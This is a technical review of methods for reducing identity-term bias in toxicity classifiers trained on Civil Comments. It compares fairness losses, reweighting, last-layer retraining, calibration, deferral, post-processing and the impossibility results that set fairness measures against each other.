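Equal losses don't guarantee equal accuracy. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.55 to the correct label of each of two comments, it gets both right at a threshold of 0.5, with an average loss of 0.60. If it assigns probabilities of 0.91 and 0.33 instead, the average loss is the same, but it gets the second comment wrong.

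Equal accuracy can also hide different kinds of error. For the label-balanced *WILDS* classifier, the false positive and false negative rates average about 24% both for comments about Black people and for comments about Muslims, but the false positive rate is higher for comments about Black people.

To test the loss, Gupta and colleagues trained only the final layer of a BERT classifier, from five random starting points. The table shows their results for comments about women and men in Civil Comments. The class-wise loss is meant to equalise the groups' losses separately for each label. The adversarial method trains the classifier against a second model, which is trained to identify the group.

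| Training loss | Overall accuracy | Comments about women | Comments about men | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 84.7% | 86.4% | 82.5% | 3.9 |
| Group Accuracy Parity | 84.4% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 0.3 |
| Class-wise loss | 84.4% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 1.8 |
| Adversarial method | 83.6% | 84.2% | 82.9% | 1.3 |

Group Accuracy Parity almost eliminated the difference in accuracy between comments about women and comments about men, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. But accuracy on comments about women fell by 1.9 points, slightly more than it rose on comments about men. The main results don't separate false positives from false negatives, so we can't tell whether the classifier flagged fewer harmless comments.

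Gender is also a fairly easy test, because the *WILDS* error rates for comments about men and women were already within two points of each other. On a second dataset, which groups tweets by their writers' estimated dialect, the loss reduced the difference in accuracy from 5.9 points to 0.1, but this doesn't measure identity-term bias.

### Six corrections on the same classifiers

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues compared six corrections on BERT and RoBERTa in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025). For race, they trained on 8,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested on 2,000, half about Black people and half about White people. They excluded comments that contained slurs or named both groups.

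The table shows the results for BERT. The third and fourth columns show the differences between the two groups' error rates, and the last column shows the average change in the predicted probability when the researchers swapped the group. All three are in percentage points.

| Correction | Accuracy | False positive difference | False negative difference | Change after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
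| None | 78.4% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Balancing groups | 79.3% | 0.3 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Balancing groups and labels | 78.0% | 2.4 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 76.8% | 5.9 | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network | 78.5% | 0.8 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| Spreading attention over more words | 79.2% | 1.0 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Causal debiasing | 78.8% | 3.9 | 8.0 | 3.8 |

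Counterfactual augmentation did best on the swap measure, which is closest to what it trains for. But it had the lowest accuracy and the largest differences in both error rates, possibly because comments about Black and White people differ in more than the identity term. A classifier that treats the terms alike can still make different mistakes on the rest of the text.

The method looked better on religion, where it reduced the false negative measure from 30.9 to 24.1 and left the false positive measure almost unchanged. No method improved every measure for race, gender and religion. The race test had about 1,000 comments per group, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

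Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on data from the 2019 Jigsaw competition, which also comes from Civil Comments, and got different results. For religion, causal debiasing improved the swap measure on only one of the four versions of BERT and RoBERTa with the first sample, but on all four with the competition data. For gender, it improved the measure on all four with the first sample and on none with the competition data. The competition test sets had only 200 to 800 comments for each type of bias, so some of this reversal may be noise.

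The researchers also tried penalising how much identity words contribute to the score. In one version for race, this reduced the difference in false negative rates from 8.9 points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the difference in false positive rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even when they chose the penalty's strength to reduce that difference. This penalty would therefore be a poor choice for a site that mainly wants to stop unequal removal of harmless comments.

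### Retraining only the last layer

Ravuru and Srivastava tested a method that keeps most of a trained classifier unchanged:

1. A language model proposes text patterns, such as a list of religious terms, and writes code to find them.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, and edited comments show which ones the classifier uses.
3. For each pattern, the algorithm draws equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without it.
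4. It retrains only the classifier's last layer on these balanced comments.

The method needs toxicity labels but no identity labels. Six of the ten patterns found in Civil Comments contained identity terms, and together they covered six of the eight identities in the *WILDS* test, all except male and female.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of identity and label, averaged over three training runs.

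| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Retraining the whole network | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Erasing the patterns from the network's representation | 65.4% | 64.6% |

Retraining the last layer did best on both models. For BERT, it lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%, but worst-group accuracy was similar to the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with human identity labels. Developers may therefore not need such labels for this method.

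For BERT, the worst group before the correction was toxic comments about Christians, so raising worst-group accuracy required catching more abuse. Higher worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the method mainly corrected false positives. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments alone may achieve much of this improvement. The *WILDS* classifier trained that way had a worst-group accuracy of 69.2%, although the balancing didn't take identity into account.

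The product of experts discounts whatever a simple model can predict from the patterns, and its effect depends on which patterns it uses. Compared with the average of three classifiers that used simpler ways of finding patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava's classifier was more accurate on harmless comments about every identity, by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, and less accurate on toxic ones, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. The largest gains were on harmless comments about Black and LGBTQ people. These figures compare corrected classifiers with each other, so they don't show how much the correction changed the original BERT classifier.

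Across all 16 groups, average accuracy was 77.6% with their patterns, 78.0% to 78.2% with the simpler ones, and 77.7% without any correction. The choice of patterns therefore mostly shifted errors from harmless comments to toxic ones. This might be acceptable to a site that removes comments automatically, but not to one trying to protect a group from abuse.

### Large language models as toxicity classifiers

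A site can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a comment is toxic. Wang and colleagues tested three small models this way on comments about Christians, Muslims and Jews. They then added an instruction not to rely on stereotypes or biases about religion. Their false positive measure adds up how far each group's false positive rate is from the average of the three groups, in percentage points.

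| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with instruction | False positive measure | False positive measure with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on Civil Comments | 85.9% | – | 5.8 | – |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 71.3% | 78.1% | 36.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 77.5% | 80.5% | 21.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 66.3% | 73.9% | 42.1 | 28.6 |

Without the instruction, all three models had much more unequal false positive rates than BERT. For the larger Qwen3 model, the rates for the most and least affected religions must have differed by at least 31 percentage points. Their false negative rates were much more equal than BERT's, with inequality measures of 3.0 to 5.2 against 30.9. The models may have flagged so many comments that they missed little abuse about any religion.

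The instruction is worth trying because it takes almost no effort to add and also improved accuracy. On race, it reduced Llama's difference in false positive rates from 11.0 to 1.9 points, but barely changed the bigger Qwen3 model's difference of about 8 points.

Asking a model to check its own decisions for bias was less useful. The smaller Qwen3 model flagged only 86 of its 4,000 decisions about comments on race as influenced by bias. Swapping the group changed the predicted probability by less than 0.1 points on average for those 86 comments, but by 2.6 points for the others. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B identified biased decisions better, but less reliably than a simple measure of how strongly the identity words affected the output.

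These models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, whose error rates may differ. The newer *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that language models were also sensitive to identity terms, but its test covers only missed hate. A site should therefore measure both kinds of error on its own comments before it relies on a language model.

A developer who only prompts a model can't apply a pairwise loss, because prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. With an open model, the developer could ask whether a comment is toxic, use the probability of the answer "yes" as a toxicity score, and fine-tune the model on pairs.

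### Why these results give no single ranking

None of the four main comparisons includes a pairwise loss.

| Comparison | Groups | Main measure | Best result | Pairwise loss included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 51 identity terms | Differences in error rates on template sentences | Adding balanced harmless text | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Women and men; two dialects | Difference in accuracy | Group Accuracy Parity | No |
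| Wang and colleagues | Race, gender and religion | Error rates and swaps | Depends on the measure | No |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Eight identities | Worst-group accuracy | Retraining the last layer | No |

Surana's 2026 test covers reweighting, a worst-group method, calibration and abstention, but it doesn't include a pairwise loss. The "gay" experiment includes pairwise losses but no pointwise classifier to compare them with.

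We also can't combine the published numbers into one ranking, because a five-point improvement doesn't mean the same thing in every test. The uncorrected BERT classifier was 78.4% accurate in Wang and colleagues' test on race and 92.6% accurate in Ravuru and Srivastava's test, although both used Civil Comments. The first test contained only comments about two racial groups, and its classifier was trained on 8,000 comments, compared with about 269,000 in the second.

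Even within one experiment, the ranking of methods depends on the measure. Counterfactual augmentation looks best if we swap identity terms and worst if we compare false negative rates. The ranking can also depend on the patterns. With last-layer retraining, Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns gave higher worst-group accuracy than a simple list of insults (71.8% against 64.8%), but with the product of experts, the insults did better (69.3% against 66.0%).

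When a classifier's bias comes mainly from unequal label proportions, reweighting single comments is the sensible first step, because it corrects the same imbalance as balanced pairs with fewer changes to training. If harmless mentions of identity terms still rank above insults after reweighting, pairs are more promising for a site that sorts comments into a moderation queue. To test whether pairs justify the extra work, researchers would need to train the same classifier with each method on the same comments and report BPSN AUC, BNSP AUC and both error rates for each group.

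## From a fairer ranking to fairer decisions

A classifier can rank every toxic comment above every harmless one and still cause a site to remove far more harmless comments about one group than about others. Suppose it gives every toxic comment a score of 0.9, every harmless comment that mentions the group 0.6, and every other harmless comment 0.1. The subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs are all 1, and the cross-group gap is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, the site removes every harmless comment that mentions the group and no other harmless comment, while at 0.7 it removes only the toxic comments.

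The AUCs are the same in both cases because they depend only on the order of the scores. The negative average equality gap is 0.5, its maximum, so it would reveal the problem. More training on BPSN pairs would correct the problem only slowly, because these pairs are already in the right order.

### Matching error rates at the thresholds that matter

In this example, the site can simply raise its threshold. Real scores overlap, and when they do, groups with equal AUCs can still have very different error rates. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) describes a bank that lends to anyone who scores above a threshold. Creditworthy people in two groups are equally likely to outrank a bad borrower, but at a threshold of 0.85 the bank rejects 30% of the creditworthy people in one group and 60% in the other. The two rates are equal only at 0.72, where the bank would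 also lend to about a quarter of the people who won't repay. Equal AUCs guarantee that the groups' error rates match at some threshold, but that may not be a threshold anyone wants to use.

Vogel and colleagues therefore train with penalties at chosen points. For harmless comments, a developer would find the threshold that flags a share α of the background, such as 5%, and penalise the difference

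share of harmless subgroup comments flagged at that threshold − α

They prove that if this difference is small at a few closely spaced points, it is also small between them. A site that hasn't chosen a threshold can therefore cover a range of thresholds.

Vogel and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS data about reoffending. Equalising the AUCs still left slightly more errors against African-American defendants among the top quarter of scores, where a court might set its threshold. Penalties at α = 1/8 and α = 1/4 almost removed the difference in that range and barely affected the overall AUC. On income data, the same penalties lowered the AUC more. They didn't test the method on text.

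### Calibration error

A threshold of 0.7 is easier to interpret if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 70% of the comments with a score of 0.7 are toxic. To measure calibration, researchers sort comments into bins by score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the expected calibration error, which for toxicity scores is

calibration error = sum over bins of (comments in bin / all comments) · |share toxic in bin − average score in bin|

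Suppose a site uses the classifier from the start of this section on 1,000 comments. Of these, 50 are harmless mentions of gay people, 20 are toxic mentions, 60 are other toxic comments and 870 are other harmless comments. The harmless mentions score 0.6 but none is toxic, so their scores are off by 0.6. All other scores are off by 0.1. The calibration error is 0.46 for comments about gay people and 0.10 for the background. Overall it is 0.125, so someone who checked only the overall figure would miss most of the problem.

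Ordinary training doesn't guarantee calibration either. Guo and colleagues found that large neural networks tend to be overconfident. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can reduce the cross-entropy by making the network's predictions more extreme.

### How weighted pairs distort probabilities

A pairwise loss alone can't set the overall level of the scores. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) notes that the best possible ranking doesn't depend on the share of positive examples, so a classifier trained only to rank need not learn how common toxic comments are.

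*A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that adding a pointwise loss to a pairwise one creates a conflict, because different scores minimise each loss. However, the proof counts pairs with equal labels, which the pairwise loss leaves out. For pairs with different labels, the pairwise loss is lowest when the difference between two comments' logits equals the difference between their true log-odds. The pointwise loss favours the same difference, so unweighted pairs distort only the overall level of the logits.

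Group weights distort the scores of some comments relative to others, as well as the overall level of the scores. With the balanced weights for Wikipedia comments, each harmless comment containing "gay" counts 12.4 times. If a classifier fits the weighted pairs perfectly, the logit of every comment containing the word falls by ln 12.4, or about 2.5, relative to background comments. The table shows the resulting scores if background comments keep their correct scores.

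| True chance that a comment with "gay" is toxic | Score after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 |

A comment that is 90% likely to be toxic now falls below a threshold of 0.5. Reweighting individual comments in the same way has the same effect, and adding an unweighted pointwise loss would partly reverse it. A network that separates toxic from harmless comments very well would be affected less, because even a shift of 2.5 leaves most of its scores near 0 or 1.

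### Calibration after reweighting and Group DRO

Surana measured how two fairness methods affect calibration. Neither these methods nor the ordinary training they were compared with is pairwise, so the results apply to pairwise losses only by analogy. The analogy is closest for reweighting, which can shift a group's scores in the same way as weighted pairs can.

Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the 160,000 training comments from Civil Comments in three ways: with ordinary cross-entropy, with more weight on comments from rare combinations of identity and label, and with Group DRO. A comment with several identities counted only towards the first.

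The table shows the results for each method in that order. The calibration gap is the subgroup's calibration error minus that of the background.

| Group | BPSN AUC: ordinary, reweighted, Group DRO | Calibration gap: ordinary, reweighted, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.780, 0.884, 0.866 | 0.077, 0.232, 0.017 |
| Black | 0.764, 0.822, 0.839 | 0.085, 0.230, 0.027 |
| Muslim | 0.823, 0.910, 0.894 | 0.061, 0.092, −0.014 |
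| Christian | 0.912, 0.972, 0.938 | 0.032, 0.049, −0.008 |
| Jewish | 0.850, 0.928, 0.883 | 0.134, 0.160, 0.011 |
| Female | 0.880, 0.940, 0.892 | 0.029, 0.069, 0.007 |
| Male | 0.865, 0.925, 0.885 | 0.033, 0.085, 0.010 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.801, 0.917, 0.896 | 0.087, 0.153, −0.004 |

Reweighting raised BPSN AUC by 0.06 to 0.12 for every group, but it widened every calibration gap. The gap tripled for comments about White people. Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926.

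BNSP AUC fell for all four groups with enough toxic comments to measure it. Reweighting overcorrected a small bias for comments about Christians. Their BNSP AUC fell from 0.951 to 0.831, so the cross-group gap changed direction and grew from 0.04 to 0.14. For comments about White people, the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.05.

Group DRO almost eliminated the calibration gaps, but only because the background became badly calibrated too. The background's calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.118. Surana also reports an overall error of 0.134 for this method. This exceeds the weighted average of the groups' errors, which should be impossible, so the exact values are uncertain.

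Small samples inflate some of the gaps. The test set has only 83 comments about Jews, an average of fewer than six for each of the 15 bins. Even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, the toxic share among six comments will often be far from their average score, and deviations in either direction add to the error. This could explain much of the gap under ordinary training, but not the reweighted classifier's gap of 0.232 for White people, which is based on 276 comments.

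The most worrying result is that reweighting gave more harmless comments very high scores. The share of harmless comments about White people scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% under ordinary training to 10.4% after reweighting, even though their average score fell from 0.214 to 0.129. For comments about gay or lesbian people, the share rose from zero to 6.4%. The score of one harmless comment, "His skin is white like the Clintons", rose from 0.91 to 0.99. A site that removes only comments above 0.9 would therefore remove many more harmless comments about these groups after reweighting, even though reweighting improved BPSN AUC.

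### Deferring uncertain comments

A site can also leave uncertain comments to human moderators. Surana measured confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, and deferred the comments with the lowest confidence. The table shows the errors that remained with ordinary training. The last three columns show each group's error rate minus the background's, in percentage points.

| Comments decided automatically | Overall error rate | White | Muslim | Female |
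|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

Deferral worked well overall and almost closed the gap for comments about women. It helped much less with comments about White people, because the classifier made many of its mistakes on them with high confidence, and moderators would rarely see those errors.

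Deferral also reduced errors after reweighting, but more slowly. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as more comments were deferred. An upward shift in all logits could cause this. The shift would move correctly classified harmless comments towards 0.5, where the site defers them, and false positives towards 1, where it does not. A developer who plans to use deferral should therefore test it together with the fairness loss.

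### Rescaling the scores

Developers can try to repair probabilities after training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled comments that the classifier wasn't trained on. A T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, the scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 from the first example become 0.75, 0.55 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would still flag every harmless mention. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that temperature scaling never changes which label is more likely, so it can correct overconfidence but can't change decisions made at a threshold of 0.5.

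Platt scaling also adds a constant, replacing z with a · z + b. With a = 1 and b = −1, the three scores become 0.77, 0.36 and 0.04, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies all three correctly. Isotonic regression is more flexible, because it fits a series of steps that never go down as the original score rises. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) applies isotonic regression after training with a pairwise logistic loss.

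All of these methods give comments with the same original score the same corrected score. If 30% of background comments with a score of 0.6 are toxic but 80% of subgroup comments with that score are, no single curve can correct the scores for both groups. Surana found that the best temperature for all three classifiers was 1.0, which leaves the scores unchanged. Surana didn't test Platt scaling, which might have worked better for Group DRO because that method had raised scores overall.

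A developer could fit a separate curve for each group, but this may undo the fairness correction. In the "gay" example, balanced weights lower the logits of comments containing the word by about 2.5. Calibrating those comments separately would add the 2.5 back, and harmless mentions would again rank above many insults.

### Separate thresholds and post-processing

In the first example, a site could use a threshold of 0.7 for comments that mention the group and 0.5 for all others. If the group's scores are all too high by the same amount, this fixes the problem without retraining. It works less well when only some harmless comments score too high, because a threshold high enough to let them through also lets abuse through. Surana searched for the best threshold for each group using comments outside the test set. On the test set, the extra error rate for comments about White people fell only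 from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and for comments about Muslims it rose from 9.3 to 11.2 points.

Post-processing methods change the scores or decisions of a trained classifier. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested two of these methods on toxic comments. One flips some decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise error rates. The other, the Fair Score Transformer, changes the scores as little as possible while bringing the groups' average scores close together, separately for toxic and harmless comments.

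Baldini and colleagues compared comments that mention a topic with comments that don't, and measured fairness as the larger of the differences in false positive rate and true positive rate. For BERT on the 2019 Jigsaw data, the Fair Score Transformer reduced this difference from 0.18 to 0.08 for religion and from 0.10 to 0.05 for gender, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for race. It adjusted for whole topics, and some specific groups didn't benefit. For comments about LGBT people, the difference stayed at 0.15. The method takes minutes on a laptop, so it's worth trying before retraining a large model.

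Adjustments that depend on identity can be criticized as unfair, because two comments with the same score can get different decisions. The objection is weaker here than in lending, since the rule depends on what a comment mentions and not on who wrote it. In favour of such adjustments, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if the same score means a different risk in two groups, decision-makers have a reason to treat the groups differently.

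The practical problems may matter more. The site has to decide which threshold applies to a comment about gay Muslims. If mentioning a group raises the threshold, people can avoid removal by adding an identity term to an insult.

### Differences between training runs

Two training runs can produce equally accurate classifiers that differ greatly in fairness. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned more than a dozen language models several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training comments and the starting values of the final layers. For DeBERTa-large on HateXplain, balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while the difference in error rates for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. On the much larger Jigsaw dataset, the fairness measure varied by up to 0.05.

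This makes small improvements from a new loss hard to interpret. If one run with a pairwise loss has a difference of 0.08 and one run without it has 0.12, the seed alone could explain the result. Surana's confidence intervals don't account for variation between seeds, because they come from resampling test comments and not from repeated training. Researchers should train each version with several seeds and report the range.

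Developers can also use the variation between runs by choosing the fairest of several equally accurate ones on a validation set, then confirming the choice on separate test comments. More training data may also help. On the Jigsaw data, fairness kept improving as the training set grew, even after accuracy had levelled off, but this didn't happen on HateXplain. Larger models were only slightly fairer on average.

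### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Better training can't remove every disagreement between fairness measures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that for any group

FPR = p / (1 − p) · (1 − PPV) / PPV · (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the group's share of toxic comments, and PPV is the share of flagged comments that are toxic. Suppose a flag is right 80% of the time and the classifier misses 25% of toxic comments, both with and without the word "gay". With 55% of comments toxic, the false positive rate is 23%. With 9% toxic, it is 1.9%. To reach 1.9% for comments with "gay" and keep flags 80% reliable, the classifier would have to miss 94% of the toxic ones.

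If the site instead equalises both error rates at 1.9% and 25%, flags become 98% reliable for comments containing "gay" and stay at 80% for the others. Some readers may find this difference acceptable, since harmless comments in both groups are equally likely to be removed.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. A classifier can't be calibrated within each group and also give harmless comments the same average score in both groups, and toxic comments the same average score in both, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of toxic comments. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. In a calibrated group, the average score equals p, which implies

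1 − average score of toxic comments = (1 − p) / p · average score of harmless comments

If harmless comments have an average score of 0.05 in both groups, toxic comments must average 0.96 in a group where 55% of comments are toxic, but only 0.49 in a group where 9% are. The two toxic averages can be equal only if harmless comments average zero, which means perfect prediction.

A site can keep calibration and equalise one kind of error, but Pleiss and colleagues show that this may require making the classifier worse for one group. Their method replaces a random share of that group's scores with the group's average. Few people would accept a system that ignores what some comments say in this way. With toxic shares of 55% and 9%, the method can equalise the average scores of harmless comments only if harmless comments containing "gay" already average 0.09 or less.

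The conflict is less severe at a single threshold. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require calibrated scores, but equal error rates only for the decisions based on those scores. A classifier can meet both requirements if it is accurate enough. For example, if 55% of comments in one group and 9% in the other are toxic, and the threshold is 0.5, a classifier that catches 75% of toxic comments and flags 5% of harmless ones in both groups can have calibrated scores. If it flags 10% of harmless comments, it can't, because most of its flags in the less toxic group would be wrong. More informative data therefore makes it easier to combine calibrated scores with equal error rates.

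When a site can't meet both, the choice depends on how it uses the scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most when a flag leads to a second look, equal false positive rates when it leads to detention, and calibration when a doctor reads the score. By the same reasoning, a site that removes comments automatically should focus on equal false positive rates, while one whose moderators read the scores needs calibration. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, because groups with different shares of positive cases can have different false positive rates even when the scores mean the same thing for everyone. That objection is weaker for "I am a gay man", because the comment is harmless no matter how many other comments about gay people are toxic.
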